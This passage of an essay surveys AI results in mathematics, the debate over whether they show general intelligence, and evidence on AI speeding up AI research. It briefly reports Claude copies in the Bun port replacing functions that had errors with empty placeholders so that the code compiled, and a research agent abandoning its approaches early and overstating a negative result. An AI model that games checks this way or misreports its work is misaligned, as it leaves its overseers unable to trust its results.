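Finding a forgotten paper is useful, especially if it describes the problem in different terms, but it shows skill at searching and reading and is little evidence that the model could have found the proof itself. A model might also reproduce the argument of such a paper from its training data without anyone recognizing it. A claim to have solved an open problem therefore needs a search of the literature as well as a check of the proof.

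### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

A matrix is a grid of numbers. In the product of two 2×2 matrices A and B, each entry is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Four entries take eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of extra additions. Two of his seven products are

p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

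The products p₃ and p₅ add up to a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry. That alone saves no multiplications, but they also help form two of the other entries.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., May 2025) reported a method that takes 48 multiplications and does work on blocks. It uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

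Finding such a method means solving a system of 4,096 equations with 2,304 unknowns. For each of the 48 products, the unknowns specify how much of each entry of A and B goes into the product, and how much of the product goes into each entry of the result. The system is very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searched for a solution indirectly, by improving a program that searches:

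1. The researchers supplied a simple starting program and a way to score it. The program began with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to reduce the error in the equations.
2. AlphaEvolve took a program from its database and put it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
3. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, or occasionally the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro) proposed changes to the code.
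4. AlphaEvolve ran the changed program and scored it by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it got there.
5. The new program went into the database with its score, and the loop began again.

Because the scoring step rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, it could check whether the equations held exactly, and nobody had to trust the language model.

The successful program came from 15 rounds of changes. Among other things, Gemini added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and a penalty that pulled the numbers toward whole and half values. Novikov and colleagues consider these changes far from trivial, but both are variations on tricks that machine-learning engineers often use. An ordinary numerical search then found the 48 products. Gemini had helped set up that search, much as Plouffe did for his formula for pi.

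The claim that AlphaEvolve was first needs qualifying, because Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result, which he published in November 2024, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. AlphaEvolve's method is not a version of Kaporin's, though. Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only ordinary fractions. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) then proved, in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, that no such conversion can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's method. If the two were versions of the same method, a conversion that worked for one would work for the other.

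Mathematicians have kept improving the result. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, applying the method to blocks within blocks takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The additions reduce that gain. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions and other simple operations for each 4×4 step. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) lowers that to 204.

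In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab, called the AlphaEvolve paper "quite spectacular". The system's breadth is better evidence of generality than the 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems, with little tailoring. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns splitting a run of whole numbers into two sets of equal size, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Every problem also had to have a score that a computer could calculate, which rules out most of mathematics.

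### A proof about numbers that don't divide one another

Erdős problem #1196 had no such score, because solving it requires a proof. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Examples include the primes and the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10 and so on). Erdős studied the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of such a set, where log is the natural logarithm.

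A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. Its sum is the total of 1/(a log a) over all members a. The open question was whether, when every member is at least x, this sum stays below 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The limit cannot be lower than 1, because the sum for numbers with exactly k prime factors approaches 1 as k increases. Jared Lichtman had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.4. In 2026 an amateur gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof that the answer is yes.

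The proof starts from a formula that number theorists have used for more than a century:

log n = sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n

Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and otherwise 0. For 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. The new idea is to treat these contributions as probabilities:

1. Start at a number n and divide it by q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, this random walk goes to 6 or to 3 with a chance of about 28% each, and to 4 with a chance of about 44%. It then continues from there.
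2. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can meet a primitive set only once.
3. Give each number n the weight 1/(n log n), and let the weight flow down along the walks. What a large number receives from above is almost exactly what it passes on.
4. The total weight that flows from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is close to 1. All the weight on the primitive set has to pass through there, and by step 2 none of it counts twice. So the sum over the set can't be much more than 1.

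Specialists had to rework the model's badly written argument before they could be sure of it. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought experts had overlooked the approach because they had all started with the same standard first step.

The formula and random walks were both familiar, but nobody had applied them to this question in this way. This is transfer in the full sense, and stronger evidence than AlphaEvolve's result because the model found the argument without a program to score its attempts. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often the model fails. People have given Erdős problems to chatbots many times, and the failures are seldom reported.

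### OpenAI's ten problems and 722 manuscripts

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. The company supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to SiliconANGLE, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten proofs had been peer reviewed at that point.

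One of the ten results was that there are groups (a kind of algebraic structure) that aren't "sofic", which roughly means that finite rearrangements can't approximate them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites reports that two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved it in ordinary chat windows soon afterward. If so, existing models could already prove this before Astra did, but nobody had asked them to. But anyone repeating a result has the advantage of knowing that a solution is within reach.

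OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. TNW reported that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, specialists mainly have to check the statement and judge its importance. Without one, they also have to check every step. The 722 manuscripts therefore contain claimed results that specialists still need to check. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement likewise doesn't establish the result without a proof that specialists have confirmed.

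Such announcements also leave out how many problems the model attempted. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be far more impressive than ten in a thousand.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI similarly says on its *FrontierMath* page about open problems that it was hard to tell whether the first Erdős problems solved by AI were significant or how much effort people had put into them. Adamczewski and Bloom try to remove these uncertainties in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems then open on his list, based on their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so nobody needs to grade the argument by hand.

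Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Five models took part in the first round. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the others solved none.

The difference between solving two problems and solving none means little. A model with a 2-in-68 chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would still have about a 13% chance of solving none. But solving even two is informative, because a system that could only apply textbook methods should rarely solve problems that an expert had chosen for their difficulty.

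Astra, which solved ten open problems in August, failed on 66 of these 68, a success rate of 3%. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose which results to announce, while Bloom chose the 68 problems without knowing which ones Astra could solve. OpenAI may also have spent far more than $300 on each problem.

According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, including Astra's two, so the low score doesn't mean that the other 66 were out of reach. As solutions are published, Epoch AI will have to check whether they have leaked into models' training data. As of late October, the latest published training cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026, before any of the known solutions existed.

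A percentage score counts every problem equally, although mathematicians consider some more significant than others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of open problems that an editorial board sorts by significance. It lists the unit distance problem, also posed by Erdős, among the areas where AI had made a significant contribution on its own by July 2026. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart.

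### New results and new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would accept most of this but still doubt that it is evidence of general intelligence. His 2025 debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, began with a disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, while Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to it by then at under 4%.

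Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it, which he calls having the idea "originarily". An originated idea needn't be new to the world. For example, a child works out for herself what a chair is before she learns the word, while a language model, in his view, copies the concept from human text. He thinks that general intelligence depends on the ability to originate ideas, and that producing a new theorem may not require that ability.

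His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives the reasoning behind this. When a person talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners infer that she could also recognize the same structures elsewhere and modify them. He thinks that inference is unsafe for a language model, because its concepts can combine in new ways but don't grow or change to fit a new context. When a machine does something impressive, he also wants people to revise two beliefs, since the machine may be more intelligent than they thought and the task may require less intelligence than they thought.

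In the debate he adds that mathematicians rarely write down how they discover things. Their papers leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas, so a model trained on the papers gets no examples of the process it would have to learn.

Demski grants that the models of 2025 did poorly on novel tasks. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible argument that assumed what it was supposed to prove. But he thinks creativity comes in degrees, and that current models have a little of it. His case has three parts:

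- A model that knows everything people have written and can reason from it step by step could reach any conclusion that follows from existing knowledge. Demski calls this the deductive closure of human knowledge, and thinks it lies well beyond what any expert can do.
- Models can also infer rules that nobody stated. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out the function's code.
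- Training on harder and harder proofs should eventually force a model to invent new abstractions in its chain of thought, because memorized tactics will run out.

Benson-Tilsen replied that Treutlein's model had only named ideas it already had. Demski thought this sounded like a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which whatever machines can't do yet counts as the essential part. He asked for concrete predictions, perhaps as a test of analogies.

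Later events favor Demski's suspicion that the faulty proofs came from how developers trained the models, and that better training could fix them. Proofs that pass Lean's check don't assume their conclusions, so at least some models can now avoid that error. The third part of his case remains unproven, because the proof for #1196 combines existing abstractions and a solution to an open problem needn't contain a new one.

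### Could any result refute the objection?

One reader of the debate raised AlphaEvolve with Benson-Tilsen, who answered that he would expect gains wherever there is algebra to grind through, and that they indicate little about AGI. Demski was also unimpressed by the example. He had seen language models guide a search through programs before, and said it was unclear how far that approach could go. Another reader later asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to Erdős problems 205 and 1051 had changed his mind. He said they had changed it very little, because proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting.

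He said he would find it alarming and confusing if mathematicians began taking many concepts straight from the models' reasoning and building further theory on them. He therefore named a possible result that would count against the objection, and he did so before the most impressive results of 2026. That makes the objection better than a standard that people change whenever a machine meets it.

But he added that he wouldn't be astounded if interesting new concepts also turned out to be available without much general intelligence. He could be right, as people were right to conclude that chess needs less general intelligence than they had assumed. Still, if he can say this after any success, no success can refute him. He and Demski could fix this by agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence of general intelligence. For example, they might look for ten definitions that first appeared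 in a model's output, weren't in the prompt, and were used by mathematicians outside the company in their own papers within three years. Each of them would also have to estimate how likely that outcome is if the models lack general intelligence.

The random walks used for #1196 would be a borderline case. If number theorists use them for many other questions about divisibility, the model will have contributed a technique, not just a single result. A defender of the objection could reply that combining a known formula with a known kind of random process doesn't create a new concept, but many techniques named after mathematicians began as combinations like this.

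Most human mathematics would fail the test of adopted concepts too. The usual research paper proves something new with methods the author learned from others, and few mathematicians ever introduce a definition that becomes standard. Benson-Tilsen himself says that most people never have the kind of idea he believes AGI requires. He can answer that these mathematicians all formed concepts for themselves as children. That is a fair defense of his theory of intelligence, but it means that adopted concepts are a poor way to detect what he is looking for, because the test would miss nearly all generally intelligent people.

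Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a given period a general system has a 5% chance of producing a new concept that others adopt, and a non-general system has a 0.1% chance. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is general would raise that to about 93% after a success, but lower it only to about 19% after a failure. So Benson-Tilsen is right that a new concept would be a much stronger sign of generality than another theorem, but the absence of one so far is weak evidence for his side.

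The absence of concepts that others take up would become stronger evidence as the output grows. If one human paper in a hundred contained such a concept, a comparable human author would have less than a one in a thousand chance of writing 722 papers without one. Mathematicians usually take years to adopt a concept, so it is too early to apply this comparison to OpenAI's manuscripts. The comparison should also allow for how much the models know. Benson-Tilsen argues that a person with the same command of every field would see connections everywhere, and that current models see surprisingly few. A good test of this claim would be to measure how often models find links like the one behind #1196 without people choosing the problems for them.

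## AI research and engineering with known methods

Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that current models can't originate ideas, they could still speed up AI development, because much of that work is writing, testing and tuning software by well-documented methods. The strongest reason for forecasters not to dismiss familiar skills is that they can bring superintelligence closer even when they are weak evidence that a system is general.

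### The argument in steps

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the term to him. Good started from a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual task. The argument from familiar skills starts from much less:

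1. AI systems can carry out known methods of engineering and experiment quickly and in many copies at once.
2. Most progress in AI comes from work of this kind.
3. AI systems can therefore speed up AI progress, even if people still supply the ideas.
4. The better systems that result speed it up further, by enough to keep the acceleration going.
5. This continues until AI reaches superintelligence.

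The main dispute is over step 2, because progress may also need ideas that such systems can't supply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defends the step. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If people only chose directions and left the rest to Claude, each could steer far more work than before.

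The essay also names a limit on this, Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its share of the work 50 times faster, the whole job goes about 14 times faster when that share is 95%, but less than twice as fast when it is half. With a half share, even infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. Step 2 therefore depends partly on how large the remaining human share is. Favaro and Clark estimate that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work.

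But the share of the work may be the wrong measure. If progress eventually stalls until someone has another idea like the transformer, faster engineering only makes the stall come sooner. Favaro and Clark consider such a stall possible but unlikely.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026.

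Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Bun's Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two more looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, then reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. Finally, the copies fixed test failures until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

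At list prices, the work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. These figures are his, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is some outside confirmation that the result is in use.

The port introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` check always runs the code inside its parentheses. Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the released program along with the code inside it, so Bun lost a step it needed for reloading changed files. This is the reverse of an altered task like adding in base 9, because the code kept its familiar look while its logic changed.

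Translating code is familiar work, and the old program and its tests largely specified what the new one had to do. The port is therefore strong evidence for step 1, but weak evidence about how Claude handles novel problems. Sumner says the team would never have put three engineers on a rewrite for a year, so the port was extra work rather than time saved. A forecaster who counts only the hours that AI saves on existing projects would miss it.

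A person still had to organize the work. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point he wanted all the code to compile, and copies of Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

Anthropic's essay reports several measures of how much Claude contributes to AI development. All of them are self-reported.

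| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3x (May 2025) | about 52x (April 2026) | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | Measures quantity, not value |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude judges the success |
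| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

In the speed test, Claude receives working code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of about 4x. Claude's result rose from 3x to 52x. Anthropic warns that the 52x result doesn't mean it can train its real models 52 times faster, since their code has much less room for speed-ups. The rise on the same test is more informative, and it shows that Claude got far better at improving a known kind of program toward a fixed goal.

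The test of choosing the next step is meant to measure research judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Even a model with exactly the researcher's judgment would often do better than the researcher here, because it would seldom repeat the particular mistake that got the moment selected. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first kind and 20% on the second would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the first kind is still some evidence that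 models are getting better at such choices.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI. The company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and says an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The extra code has made human review a bottleneck, as expected from Amdahl's law.

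Anthropic has an interest in appearing to be ahead, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was preparing to go public at the time. But it published most of these caveats itself. The figures show that AI is speeding up parts of the company's work, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

### Research with and without a score

One of Anthropic's experiments went beyond engineering to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000.

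The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than follow a set procedure. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research tasks that had no score to aim for. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone has supplied the right answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the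 results.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents didn't. However, the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

On the alarm question, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that no alarm of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference a "'proof by example' fallacy". On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

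The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents were weaker at responding to criticism. Their AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the authors later criticized, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Anthropic describes routine progress as seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, but this result suggests that those steps can take a good deal of judgment when no score shows whether the fix worked.

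The study is small, and its reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, they gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That model failed in similar ways, although it used its budget too fast instead of too slowly. Both companies have since released stronger models.

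AI-written papers have also passed blind review, including one from the company Intology, produced with some human help, at a major language-technology conference in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues' result is decent evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't take over a research project of this kind. It is weaker evidence against step 2 because, as the researchers acknowledge, AI progress may not depend much on such projects. Agents that do all the engineering can still save people a lot of time, even if people make the difficult judgments.

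### Can systems trained on human work go far beyond it?

Another objection is that a language model learns to imitate human text. More training makes it better at this, but its training data contain no work by anyone far more intelligent than the best humans. It might write in one pass what takes a team weeks of editing, but it would still have no examples above that team's level to imitate.

Such a system could write new training text for its successor, but this may get more expensive with every generation. Suppose a system k times as capable needs k times as much text, and each page costs k times as much to produce because the system writing it must be larger. The text for each generation then costs k² times as much as for the last. If capability doubled three times, the cost would rise 64-fold. Both assumptions are guesses, but if they are roughly right, each round of improvement could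 be harder than the one before, even with tireless AI engineers.

But a model can learn by trial and error as well as by imitation. Developers can let it attempt a task many times, have a program check the results, and train it to do more of whatever succeeded. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and the same approach suits mathematics that a computer can check and programs that have tests. In Anthropic's speed test, developers would need only a timer and a set of checks to reward a trick that no engineer had used.

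Trial and error works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes to learn from, but if one in a billion works, they will almost certainly yield none. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because when a program plays against itself, one side always wins, however badly it plays. The check also has to measure the right thing. The empty placeholders in the Bun port would have passed a check that tested only whether the code compiled.

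Many important questions, such as whether a research direction is worth a year of work, have no quick check. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers could perhaps provide one, since theirs found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so it couldn't show whether these AI reviewers would recognize a good one.

Trial and error is therefore a convincing answer to the claim that human text limits what AI can do, but it is less convincing for the parts of research where the agents failed, because those parts are also the hardest to score.

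### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the acceleration may fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI development as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

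As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% more capable models speed up research by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5, and that 5% faster research makes the next models 6% more capable, an elasticity of 1.2. The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. An initial gain of 10% then leads to smaller and smaller gains of 6%, 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25% including the first 10%. If the first elasticity were 1 instead of 0.5, the strength would be 1.2, and the gains would grow with each round (10%, 12%, 14.4%).

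Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing estimates that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. Two of the economists call their choice of numbers "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do. They are least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable, which is close to the dispute over step 2. They also list things that could stop an acceleration, such as a shortage of data, computing power or experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

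Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, is more confident. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that an AI model has a better than 60% chance of fully training its successor by the end of 2028. That wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either. In its essay, Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on available computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods.

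Step 5 is a separate difficulty because superintelligence requires excellence in nearly every field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities from narrow ones, since AI systems might keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Favaro and Clark expect the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. Neither a 52-fold speed-up nor a translated program tests that expectation. A better test would be whether models built with more help from AI also improve faster in fields their developers weren't targeting.
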